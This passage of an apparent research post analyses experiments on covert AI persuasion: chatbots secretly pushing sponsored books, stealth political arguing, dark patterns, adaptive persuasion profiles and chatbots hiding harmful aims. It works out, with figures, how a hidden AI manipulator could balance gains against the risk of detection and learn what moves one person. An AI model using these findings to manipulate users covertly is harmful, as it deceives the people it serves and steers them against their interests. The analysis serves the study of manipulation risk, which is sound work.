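| Warnings about other books | 55 points | 38 points | 20.9 points | 3.6 points |

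With the other tactics included, the changes account for 11.8 of the 20.5 points. Adding measures of writing style, mainly word count, raises the explained share of the gap to over 90 per cent. So the hidden chatbot seems to have done worse mostly because it treated rival books more fairly and said less about why the sponsored book suited the particular reader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to how quickly it supplies information, which suggests that a persuader who has to be brief to look neutral gives up a lot.

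The links are correlations, however. A shopper who shows interest in a sponsored book invites the chatbot to say more about it, and would have been more likely to choose it anyway. The mediation analysis therefore can't prove that restoring any one of the habits linked to sales would bring the sales back.

If the estimates are roughly right, manipulators may lose less persuasive power by hiding their intent as they get better at it. Warnings about other books had the strongest link to sales, and the chatbot that hid its intent gave almost a third fewer of them. It may not have needed to cut back, because a remark that a novel "starts slowly" sounds candid, and a shopper is unlikely to check whether the chatbot was as critical of the sponsored novel. The models were told to be subtle and had to guess what people would notice. A manipulator who could test its guesses might keep more of what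 works.

The drop in personalisation matters for anyone who learns by probing. Dana's chatbot found out that she works nights, but to benefit from this it had to mention night journeys, which showed her that it had been listening. Probes are less useful to a manipulator that must avoid appearing to tailor its message. The loss may be small in political argument, where tailoring adds little anyway, but larger in a sale or a scam.

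### Finding out afterwards

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take one dollar instead. About a third kept the book in every condition. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, because people the chatbot had steered valued their books as much as anyone else did. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people preferred a dollar. They can't have cared much about the choice, which probably made them easy to steer.

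The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing, and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among users of each of the three persuading chatbots, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book. It fell by 3.2 points among users of the placement chatbot and by 1.2 points among users of the search page, though the 1.2-point drop could be due to chance.

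Salvi and colleagues describe the fall as reactance, but they did not measure anger. People may instead have reasoned that a book praised by a biased source was probably not so good. The labelled chatbot caused the same fall as the others, although its customers had known about the promotion from the start. The hidden chatbot caused it too, even though fewer of its customers had a sponsored book to regret. If the regret was mostly about sponsored books, each sale made by stealth was a little more likely to be regretted than a sale made openly.

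A manipulator who only wants the sale can tolerate losing one in seven, especially since most customers never learn the truth. But the experiment measured regret about a single cheap book, so it doesn't show how many people would keep using a chatbot that had deceived them.

### Waiting for the subject to come up

Shoppers who open a bookselling chatbot have already raised the subject the seller wants to discuss, an advantage political persuaders rarely have. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a persuader has to wait for the subject to come up. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups in an eight-week experiment. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third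 used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of conversations with a chatbot that hid its intent moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. On Dana's scale, the chatbot that hid its intent would have gained less than 1 point in eight weeks, and the open one about 7 points in one conversation.

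The stealth effect is hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations. The true effect could therefore be zero or as large as 0.12, which is still only a third of the open conversation's effect.

The 0.034 combines two costs of stealth, and the experiment doesn't separate them. A hidden argument may be weaker than an open one, and a chatbot that waits for its subject may hardly ever get to argue. Suppose that a share *f* of the users had the equivalent of one full conversation about the policy, and that hidden arguments kept a share *h* of the open effect. The average effect would then be 0.36 × *f* × *h*. For that to equal 0.034, *f* × *h* has to be about 0.09, and many combinations fit:

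| Users who discussed the policy at length | Share of the open effect that hidden arguments kept |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 100% | 9% |

If hiding intent reduces persuasion by 60 per cent, as it did with books, then about a quarter of the users must have discussed the policy at length. If anything, that share seems too high, because people ask chatbots about recipes, spreadsheets and sore knees, and few return repeatedly to one economic policy. So most of the gap probably comes from the chatbot having few chances to argue, and the rest from weaker arguments. The effects of arguments from the early weeks may also have faded by the end. A cleaner experiment would give some people a chatbot that argues openly and others one that argues covertly, with both arguing only when the user brings up the policy.

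The distinction between hiding intent and waiting for an opening matters less to a manipulator than to a researcher, because a manipulator has to wait in order to stay hidden. A chatbot that keeps turning from recipes to tax policy will soon make people wonder why, so it must either pass up most of its chances to argue or reveal its intent. The exception is a subject that the target raises unprompted. If Dana asks a chatbot every week how to get to work, it can bring up the congestion charge each time without seeming to push.

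### Pushing less hard

A persuader can also use less pressure without hiding anything. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) studied this in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Dark patterns are interfaces designed to confuse people, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something.

Americans answered about ten minutes of questions on privacy, then waited while a screen claimed to be calculating their "privacy propensity score". The researchers told everybody that they had a heightened concern for their privacy and that a data protection plan had already signed them up. It would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. People could accept the plan or decline it, and chance decided how hard declining would be:

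- The control group had a plain choice between accepting and declining.
- The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". Anyone who picked the second had to choose a statement such as "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history".
- The aggressive version began in the same way but then showed up to three screens of text about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown. A final screen asked people to confirm, and anyone who chose "No, cancel" counted as having accepted.

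Strahilevitz, in slides also called *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, reports the results:

| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit the survey | not given | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

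The mild version more than doubled acceptance of the plan without making people measurably angrier. The aggressive version got even more sign-ups, but it doubled the share of people who expressed anger, worsened the average mood by about half a standard deviation, and drove one person in nine to quit. Luguri and Strahilevitz call this a backlash. The aggressive version did not backfire, though, because far more people accepted the plan than in the control group, even if everyone who quit is counted as refusing.

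The bad mood came entirely from people who declined the plan, partly because someone who clicked "Accept" on the first screen never saw a countdown. Only people who tried to refuse learned how aggressive the design was. This is a problem for a manipulator who needs several attempts, because it loses goodwill with the people who hold out, and they are the only ones it still has to persuade.

The aggressive version produced 26 extra sign-ups per 100 people. The mild version produced 12 fewer, giving up 46 per cent of that gain, but about 10 fewer people quit and about 7 fewer expressed anger. The company therefore gave up about 0.7 sign-ups for each person it avoided alienating, whereas the bookselling chatbot gave up 2.7 sales for each detection it avoided. Restraint was a much better trade for the company because the aggressive screens irritated people so openly. A company that expects to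 deal with its customers again could easily prefer the mild version, though one that doesn't might not.

A further experiment with 3,777 people varied the tactics one at a time. Some of the more deceptive ones, such as showing the price only in small grey print or claiming that only three trial memberships remained, put people in a better mood than the plain offer did. Strahilevitz also describes a question with a confusing double negative. 33.4 per cent of people gave the answer that signed them up, and half of them later said that they had not accepted the plan.

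People can't resent a trick they haven't discovered. The researchers measured mood within minutes, before they explained the deception and long before a real company would have sent a bill. The lack of backlash therefore shows only that mild pressure and small print do not annoy people at the time. A backlash might still come later, since some people in the bookselling experiment changed their minds once they learned the truth.

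A manipulator also loses less by holding back with some people than with others. Less educated people were more likely to give in to the mild version, even after the researchers controlled for income and other differences, but the same wasn't true of the aggressive version. Any protection from making manipulators hold back is therefore weakest for people who give in to mild manipulation.

### Comparing the costs

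| Experiment | Gain from the bolder approach | Gain from the restrained approach | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns | 26 points | 14 points | 46% |
| Books | 34.4 points | 13.9 points | 60% |
| Eight weeks of politics | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.034 standard deviations | 91% |

These percentages measure different kinds of restraint. The bookselling chatbot concealed its bias, the data protection plan came with fewer obstacles, and the political chatbot both concealed its aim and waited for the target to bring up the subject. The percentages also concern a cheap book, a free trial and an opinion on economic policy, so the differences between them could have many causes. Still, restraint removed about half of the gain when the target was already facing the relevant decision, and nearly all of it when the target had to bring up the subject.

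Half is a substantial loss, but the restrained approach still worked much better than no persuasion in both cases. It doubled acceptance of a dubious product and increased sponsored choices by half. The manipulator's caution therefore only partly protects people who notice nothing.

Hiding intent lowers the risk of each attempt, but a manipulator that makes more attempts to compensate for their weaker effect may not reduce its overall risk. If each hidden message keeps 40 per cent of its effect, it raises Dana's support by 3.2 points, and three would raise it by 9.6, more than the 8 points from one unrestrained message. If she notices each hidden message at the hidden chatbot's rate of 14.6 per cent, independently of the others, the probability that she notices at least one of three is 1 − 0.854³, or about 38 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for a single unrestrained conversation. The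 true probability could be lower, since someone who misses a tactic once may well miss it again, or higher if small suspicions accumulate. The total gain would probably be less than 9.6 points, because later messages usually add less than earlier ones.

### Getting people to listen at all

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that experiments on persuasion leave out the hardest part. People in a study have already agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very firmly, and tend to trust what they are reading, whereas a canvasser on a doorstep has to win attention before the door closes. The experiments that find large effects do rely on people who agreed to take part. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), for example, leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in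 survey experiments with a total of 19,145 responses or participants, all of them recruited. Kalla similarly concludes from the eight-week experiment that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

If this is right, an open persuader may do well with everyone who stays to listen but lose most people before the conversation starts. The bookselling experiment didn't measure that loss. If the open conversation moves people by 0.36 standard deviations but only one person in ten agrees to have it, the average effect across everybody is 0.036, almost exactly the same as the effect of eight weeks of stealth.

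Tadepalli supports the argument with evidence from the American midterm elections of 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that sent texts from an AI chatbot reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about 3 in every 1,000 people texted. Covert foreign operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

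Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A party can lose an election despite effective advertising. Comparing its result with the last polls can reveal only persuasion that happened after those polls, because earlier persuasion would have raised both. OpenAI's report covers only the foreign operations it found, and an operation that hid well enough to succeed would be less likely to be among them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns use the texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so a low response rate doesn't show that persuasion failed.

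There is also disagreement about what counts as persuasion. Tadepalli deliberately considers only the direct communication of information and opinions, which excludes cases such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, had already concluded that AI's success in the laboratory probably doesn't carry over to the world, but counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasion skills. On that broader view, the difficulty of getting people to listen limits what AI can do now, but a more capable system might overcome it.

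The argument also applies much less when the target starts the conversation. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 45 per cent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. A shopper who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy has already given it attention and some trust, and a manipulator behind the chatbot doesn't have to risk suspicion by raising the subject. The political chatbot in the eight-week experiment also had its users' attention, but mostly for other subjects.

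Where attention is scarce, ignoring a persuader also protects people by limiting what it can learn. The campaign learned something from each voter who answered its texts, whether or not the conversation changed their mind, but almost nothing from the 98 per cent who never replied, because they might have been hostile, busy or asleep.

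## How many attempts it takes to learn what works on one person

Even a target who replies may reveal little. Dana may have rejected the guilt trip because guilt never works on her, because she disliked that one sentence, or because she had slept badly. The chatbot could find out which only by trying again. How many tries it would need depends on how much people differ in what persuades them, and on how much it can learn about what persuades one person from its attempts on others.

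### Appeals that work on average but not on everyone

An influence strategy is a way of making a request that doesn't depend on what the request is for. A fitness service can cite expert coaches (authority), mention how many others are exercising (consensus), or warn that an opportunity will soon pass (scarcity). Researchers usually study the average effect of such strategies. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, instead exposed the same people to these strategies repeatedly to estimate how well each one worked on each person.

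In their first experiment, strategies that worked on average had a negative estimated effect on many participants. The second experiment found the same over three sessions, a week apart, and passing moods could not explain the differences between people. Personality questionnaires, such as those that measure how much someone enjoys thinking things through, explained at most a small part of them. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, cite this research for the finding that appeals to authority raise compliance on average but can be counterproductive for up to 35 per cent of people.

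A negative effect here presumably means that someone complied less than she would have with a plain request, which is not necessarily backfire. Chance also produces some negative estimates. Suppose everyone agrees to a plain request half the time and to an authority appeal 60 per cent of the time, and a researcher tries each 20 times per person. About one person in five would still agree less often to the authority appeal. Because the variation appeared again over three weeks, it is better evidence of real differences between people than the negative estimates alone.

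If the 35 per cent figure is right, a manipulator could gain a lot by knowing its target. If a strategy's effects follow a bell curve and 35 per cent of them are below zero, their standard deviation is about 2.6 times their average. Suppose three strategies each raise support for the congestion charge by 3 points on average, and their effects vary this much between people. A chatbot that picked one without knowing Dana would gain 3 points on average, while one that knew exactly how she responds to each could pick the best and gain nearly 10 on average, provided that her responses to the three were unrelated. The 10 points are an upper limit, because no real persuader knows a person this well.

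The effects of some appeals vary much less from person to person. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 claims after reading social-media posts that either disagreed about the claim or formed a consensus. Almost all moved towards the consensus. Believing a claim is different from complying with a request, but this suggests that a manipulator can cite a consensus without first learning about the person it is talking to.

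### A system that learns from refusals

Kaptein and van Halteren built a system that estimates how well each strategy works on a person and uses those estimates, together called a persuasion profile, to choose the next message. The system's users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. The service emailed a reminder after three days without an upload and another after six. The system could send the standard email or add a short passage based on authority, consensus or scarcity. If the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening the email, the system counted a success for the strategy used.

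Raw success rates are misleading after a few tries. Someone who ignores the first authority message has a success rate of zero, but it would be rash to conclude that authority never works on her. The system therefore combines her record with what it expects of people in general. If a strategy has succeeded *k* times in *n* tries, the estimate is

(*k* + *M*μ) / (*n* + *M*)

where μ is the expected success rate in the population and *M* is the weight of that expectation, measured in tries. Suppose μ is 0.5, *M* is 10, and Dana has refused a strategy five times out of five. The estimate is (0 + 5) / (5 + 10), or 0.33. The population counts as ten earlier tries, five of them successful, so five refusals lower the estimate without taking it to zero.

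The right value of *M* depends on how alike people are. In this model, people's true success rates vary around μ with a variance of μ(1 − μ) / (*M* + 1), so an *M* of 10 suits a population in which those rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If people differ more than that, *M* should be smaller, because other people's responses predict Dana's less well. Kaptein and van Halteren had no data on how users would respond, so they started with a variance of 0.1, which gives an *M* of only about 1.5. With so little weight on the population, one ignored message lowers an estimate from 0.5 to 0.3.

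For each message, the system draws a random success rate for every strategy from the rates that remain plausible given the record, and uses the strategy with the highest draw. If it always used the strategy with the highest estimate, an unlucky start could permanently rule out a good one. A strategy with few tries has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is sometimes chosen despite a mediocre estimate. In the example, if the only alternative to the refused strategy were an untried one, the refused strategy would still be chosen about one time in five. To learn efficiently, the system has to keep sending Dana some messages that will probably fail by its own estimates.

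In the six-month trial, 1,129 users each received one of four kinds of reminder, chosen at random. The authority group got the appeal that had scored highest when 80 other people rated the messages.

| Reminders | Average number per user | Success rate | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard email | 9.1 | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Always authority | 9.0 | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random strategy | 8.9 | 25.6% | 20.8% |
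| Adaptive | 9.4 | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The standard email, which used no influence strategy, had the highest success rate, although the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The only benefit of adapting appeared in how quickly reminders lost their effect. Success fell as users received more reminders, but it fell more slowly in the adaptive group than in the standard and authority groups. It also fell more slowly than in the random group, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The fitted model implies that a typical user four weeks into the trial would respond to the ninth reminder about 19 per cent of the time with adaptive messages, 16 with random ones and 14 with the standard email. These figures are rough because the model assumes that all the groups started at the same rate. The differences in dropout could also be due to chance.

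After about nine tries, learning about each person was at best slightly better than varying the message. The messages may have been too weak or the tries too few. Users did differ in which strategies worked on them, since the model fitted the data better when it allowed for this. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) reports more success with another system, an online shop that earned more with persuasion profiles than without them.

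A manipulator has to choose between strategies rather than use them all at once. In *Means based adaptive persuasive systems*, Kaptein, Duplinsky and Markopoulos (2011) found that a single well-chosen strategy produced more compliance than several together. They also found that disclosing the intent to persuade could reduce compliance, which fits the experiments with warnings, and that letting people help choose the strategy could increase it. If the chatbot asked Dana whether she would rather hear from a traffic expert or from other drivers, she might welcome the question, and her answer would replace several tries.

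### Large differences are quick to find

Nine tries is a very small experiment. Researchers usually want at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. If two messages succeed at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tries needed for each message is approximately

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

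Distinguishing a message that works 60 per cent of the time from one that works 50 per cent takes about 385 tries of each. At one reminder every three days, that would take more than six years. If the rates are 70 and 30 per cent, 21 tries of each are enough, which would still take four months.

But a manipulator can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would accept. It can try each message five times, continue with whichever did better, and toss a coin if they tie. The last column of the table shows how much this raises the success rate of later messages, compared with picking one of the two at random.

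| True success rates | Tries of each for a reliable test | Chance of picking the better message after five tries of each | Gain in later success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 62% | 1 point |
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 73% | 5 points |
| 70% and 30% | 21 | 90% | 16 points |
| 80% and 20% | 7 | 98% | 29 points |

A manipulator needs hundreds of tries to find small differences in how well approaches work, but loses very little by never finding them. Large differences are worth finding and show up within about ten tries. The need for hundreds of tries, shown in the second column, therefore protects people less than it seems to.

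Real people are harder to test than the table implies. Each attempt can change how someone responds to the next, as when users grew tired of reminders, so a message may look worse only because it came later. There are also usually more than two approaches to compare. Above all, some decisions happen only once. A swindler can't ask Dana for her life savings ten times to see which wording works, so he would have to learn from smaller requests and hope the lessons carry over. Kaptein and van Halteren think such lessons can carry over, because a strategy is separate from the request it supports. That is plausible, but their trial involved only one kind of request.

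A conversation can also reveal far more than a yes or a no. Dana told the chatbot about her night shifts in one sentence when it asked. It could not have learned about them from ignored reminders, however many it sent.

### Learning from other people instead

A manipulator can also test its messages on other people first. Everything it learns from them goes into μ in the formula for a persuasion profile, so it can start with the strategy that works best on average and needs to experiment on Dana only to learn how she differs from that average.

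Population data could also show that people come in types, such as the 100 or so standard profiles that *levels of superpersuasion* suggested. If each yes-or-no question halved the number of remaining profiles, seven questions would be enough to find the right one among 100. Real answers are less reliable. If one in five were misleading, information theory implies that it would take about 24 questions on average to identify the profile with confidence. That would make for a long conversation, but it is far fewer than 385 tries of each of two messages.

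Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to change someone's political views. They used these to train a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's views would change. In later conversations with other people, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one the second model predicted would be most persuasive. The other replies were tested only on the second model, so the person never saw them and could not notice the tests.

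Choosing among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of two open-source models by 2.3 points on a 0–100 scale. A small model that could run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

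Population data can replace tries on one person only to the extent that people are alike. If they are very alike, *M* is large and the manipulator knows most of what it needs before it meets Dana, so a profile of her would add little. A profile would be more useful if people differ greatly, but then other people's responses are a poor substitute for hers.

### When the same message works on nearly everyone

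Many of the message choices that researchers have tested make little difference to persuasion. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of writing a message. Messages that told a story had an average advantage of *r* = 0.07 over those that didn't. Stressing gains instead of losses had an average advantage of 0.02, and presenting both sides of an argument instead of one had none. The median across all 30 choices was 0.10, which is about the difference between persuading 60 per cent of people and persuading 50 per cent. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that detecting a difference of that size takes 780 people.

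They also estimated the range in which the next study's result for each choice would probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, that range included zero, so the version that is better on average could easily do worse the next time someone uses it. Specifying the kind of audience or message hardly helped. The two choices that gave a dependable advantage were giving more evidence and using a sales trick in which the persuader confuses people with an odd phrase, then offers a reason to say yes.

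A manipulator that picks a style blindly therefore loses little on average, though it may lose more in some cases. These studies compare groups, so they cannot rule out the individual differences that Kaptein and Eckles found. If two halves of an audience respond in opposite ways, large effects on individuals could cancel out in the average.

Experiments with AI have tested tailoring to individuals more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations in which the model had information about the person with conversations in which it had none. In the simplest version, they gave it the person's initial rating of the issue and a written explanation of that rating. In others, they trained models on data that also included nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average, having this information moved views by an extra 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and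 no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, reports a contrary result. In the study, 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher when they faced GPT-4 with these facts than when they faced a human without them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The facts did not make human opponents more persuasive.

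The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and each version took part in only 150 debates. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants, so their study deserves more weight. But the two settings may also really differ. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument mattered, and knowing the opponent helps with that choice. A model that can write several paragraphs can include every argument and let the reader find the one that suits her.

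Experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, support this explanation. They matched AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The models used the same facts-first instructions with everybody and moved views 4.6 points further than the debaters. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Under those limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

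The unrestricted AI also did better than humans on all ten issues and in 46 of 49 subgroups, such as people of a particular age or political leaning. There was little sign that an approach that worked on one group failed on another, which is when adapting would help a persuader most. The same approach may not suit every goal, because facts that change opinions are less effective at getting people to act. So when the aim was to raise money for a charity, the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, again choosing the approach for the task rather than for the individual donor. The AI raised 17 pence more of each £1 bonus than a control conversation did, compared with 6 pence more for professional fundraisers.

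These results contradict Kaptein and Eckles less directly than they seem to, because the AI experiments tailored messages to demographics and stated attitudes. Kaptein and Eckles had found that questionnaires predict little about which strategies work on someone. A record of how Dana responded to earlier attempts might still be more useful than her age and party. The email trial tested that idea and found at most a small benefit, but it used weak messages and about nine tries per person. How much a long record of someone's responses would help a skilled persuader is still unknown.

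### Persuading people without understanding them

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader needs to know the target. The target chooses between three policy proposals, knows only some of their effects, and cares about some effects more than others. The persuader knows all the effects and wants one proposal to win. The target will choose that proposal if it learns two particular facts, but will choose another if it learns everything. So the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants, then reveal only the right facts.

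OpenAI's o3 model tried to persuade a computer program that chose strictly by its preferences. It won 65 per cent of games when it could see those preferences and what the program knew, but only 6 per cent when it had to ask, although the program answered every question truthfully. Human persuaders won 29 per cent of the games in which they had to ask. They asked about six questions per game, compared with o3's five, and revealed half as many facts. Not knowing the target reduced o3's success almost as much as the protective argument implies it should.

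The result changed when people took over the program's role, with the same kinds of preferences and a bonus for choosing in line with them. Without seeing those preferences, o3 won 51 per cent of games and human persuaders won 34 per cent. There were only 43 and 44 such games, and the gap between them could be due to chance. But o3 clearly did much better against people than against the program. People may have volunteered what the program revealed only when asked, or responded to rhetoric that the program ignored. The model dates from April 2025, and newer ones may be better at asking questions, which would make them more dangerous, mainly to careful targets.

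Manipulative tactics may also be less necessary than they seem. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems, with advice from one of three chatbots. The first tried to help. The second secretly aimed to steer people towards a harmful option. The third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

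In decisions about money, people switched to a harmful option about 60 per cent of the time, whether the chatbot had only a hidden aim or also used manipulative tactics. That was roughly twice as often as with the helpful chatbot. In emotional decisions, they switched 42 per cent of the time with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 13 per cent with the helpful one. Adding the tactics therefore did not increase harmful choices, although it shifted people's ratings of the options somewhat further in the money decisions. The tactics may also have made the influence easier to notice. In the money decisions, 29 per cent of people who met the tactics mentioned signs of influence without being asked about hidden motives, compared with 13 per cent of those who met the hidden aim alone. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the difference is about six people.

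If those figures are right, a manipulator has little reason to learn which tactic works best on Dana. It can decide what it wants her to do and persuade her through an ordinary, helpful-sounding conversation.

### When probing is worth the risk

The first premise of the protective argument, that a manipulator has to experiment, seems mostly wrong for political opinions. If knowing someone adds 0.43 points to an effect of about 9, a manipulator that knows nothing about her loses around 5 per cent of its influence. It therefore doesn't need to run experiments that she could notice.

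This also limits how much Dana has to fear from a chatbot that adapts to her every reply, since it would have little advantage over one that gives everyone the same long list of facts. Relying on facts exposes the manipulator in a different way, because people can check them and are better at rejecting doubtful claims than at spotting motives. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods in their 2025 experiments made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. At that rate, Dana would hear six or seven inaccurate claims in a conversation, and could catch one if she knew enough to recognise it.

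Where people differ more, a manipulator has to weigh what it could learn against the risk that the target notices. Suppose again that noticing halves an 8-point gain, a loss of 4 points. Probing that adds 0.43 points is then worthwhile only if it raises the probability of detection by less than about 11 percentage points. The size of that increase depends on how visible each attempt is.

With the three strategies whose effects vary widely between people, a chatbot that picks one blindly gains 3 points, and one that knows Dana perfectly gains nearly 10. Even if she were certain to notice the probing and that halved the effect, the chatbot would still gain more than by picking blindly, at nearly 5 points. The risk of detection within a single conversation therefore discourages probing mainly when the manipulator has little to learn. Otherwise, only a more lasting penalty, such as Dana refusing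 to talk to it again, would make probing not worthwhile.

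## How visible the test messages have to be

Dana's chatbot could learn about her in at least five ways, and some are much easier to notice than others.

### From watching to pressing

| Probe | Example | What Dana would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Watching ordinary behaviour | The chatbot records that she writes at five in the morning | That anything is keeping a record |
| Asking a question | It asks whether she has children | Why it wants to know |
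| Varying the wording of normal help | It answers some travel questions with figures and others with drivers' stories | A pattern across many answers |
| Making a small request | It asks her to sign up for news about the charge | That her answer matters more than the sign-up |
| Pressing and watching for refusal | It tells her that she is harming her children | Only the message itself |

The order reflects how much Dana would have to work out, and nobody seems to have tested it by comparing all five. The order of the middle rows is debatable. Dana can see a question even when its purpose is hidden, but she may never see a change of wording, because she reads only the version she gets.

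Watching is the hardest to notice because it needs no message. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 per cent of consumers realise they share their browsing history when they use an ordinary web browser. But watching reveals little about what would persuade someone. If Dana opens a page about night buses, the chatbot can tell that buses interest her, but not whether a message about buses would change her mind. To find that out, it has to send some messages that mention buses and some that don't.

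A small request is riskier because it gives Dana a reason to wonder why she is being asked. It can also change the person it tests. *Persuasive Messages* (Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch, 2014) describes research by Cialdini and colleagues on the foot-in-the-door tactic, in which a persuader makes a small request before a larger one. The tactic worked only on people with a strong preference for acting consistently, about half of the participants. So if Dana signs up for news about the charge, the chatbot may have learned something about her and made her a little more likely to agree next time.

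### Questions that earn goodwill

Some probes make people like whoever is probing them, contrary to the protective argument's assumption that every probe is a risk to the manipulator. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) paired 398 strangers for 15-minute text chats. They told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four, and to keep this instruction secret. The partners, unaware of the instruction, liked people who asked many questions more than those who asked few (*d* = 0.35). In a second experiment, where both partners had instructions, the difference was slightly smaller (*d* = 0.27).

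The kind of question seems to matter. People who asked more follow-up questions, which invite someone to say more about what they have just said, were better liked, but asking more questions that changed the subject was not linked to liking. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers randomised only the number of questions, and someone who asks good follow-up questions may be better company in other ways. The chatbot changed the subject when it asked about Dana's children and followed up when it asked what worried her about the charge. The follow-up was both more likeable and more useful as a probe, since it led to the subject of her night shifts.

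People told to ask many questions were not significantly better at predicting their partner's tastes in things like cooking and sport than people told to ask few. Huang and colleagues suggest that having to think up questions may have stopped people from remembering the answers. A chatbot that keeps the whole conversation on record has less trouble recalling them.

The goodwill also depended on being the person asked. When 612 other people read transcripts from the second experiment, they preferred those who had answered many questions to those who had asked many. So a friend who read Dana's chat would probably not share any warmth she felt towards the chatbot. Similarly, observers in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments suspected a flatterer sooner than the person being flattered did.

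These results appear sound. An independent audit, described in *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025), found minor reporting errors but confirmed the conclusions. A further study found that speed daters who asked more follow-up questions got more second dates, but Kluger and Malloy reanalysed its data in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* and reached different conclusions, which the original researchers dispute.

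The experiments apply less clearly to manipulation. Participants knew they were there to get to know each other, so they expected questions, and nobody had anything to sell. Someone who expects a sales pitch may interpret the same questions differently. Still, the questioners were following secret instructions, and their partners liked them more for asking.

### What it costs to vary a message at random

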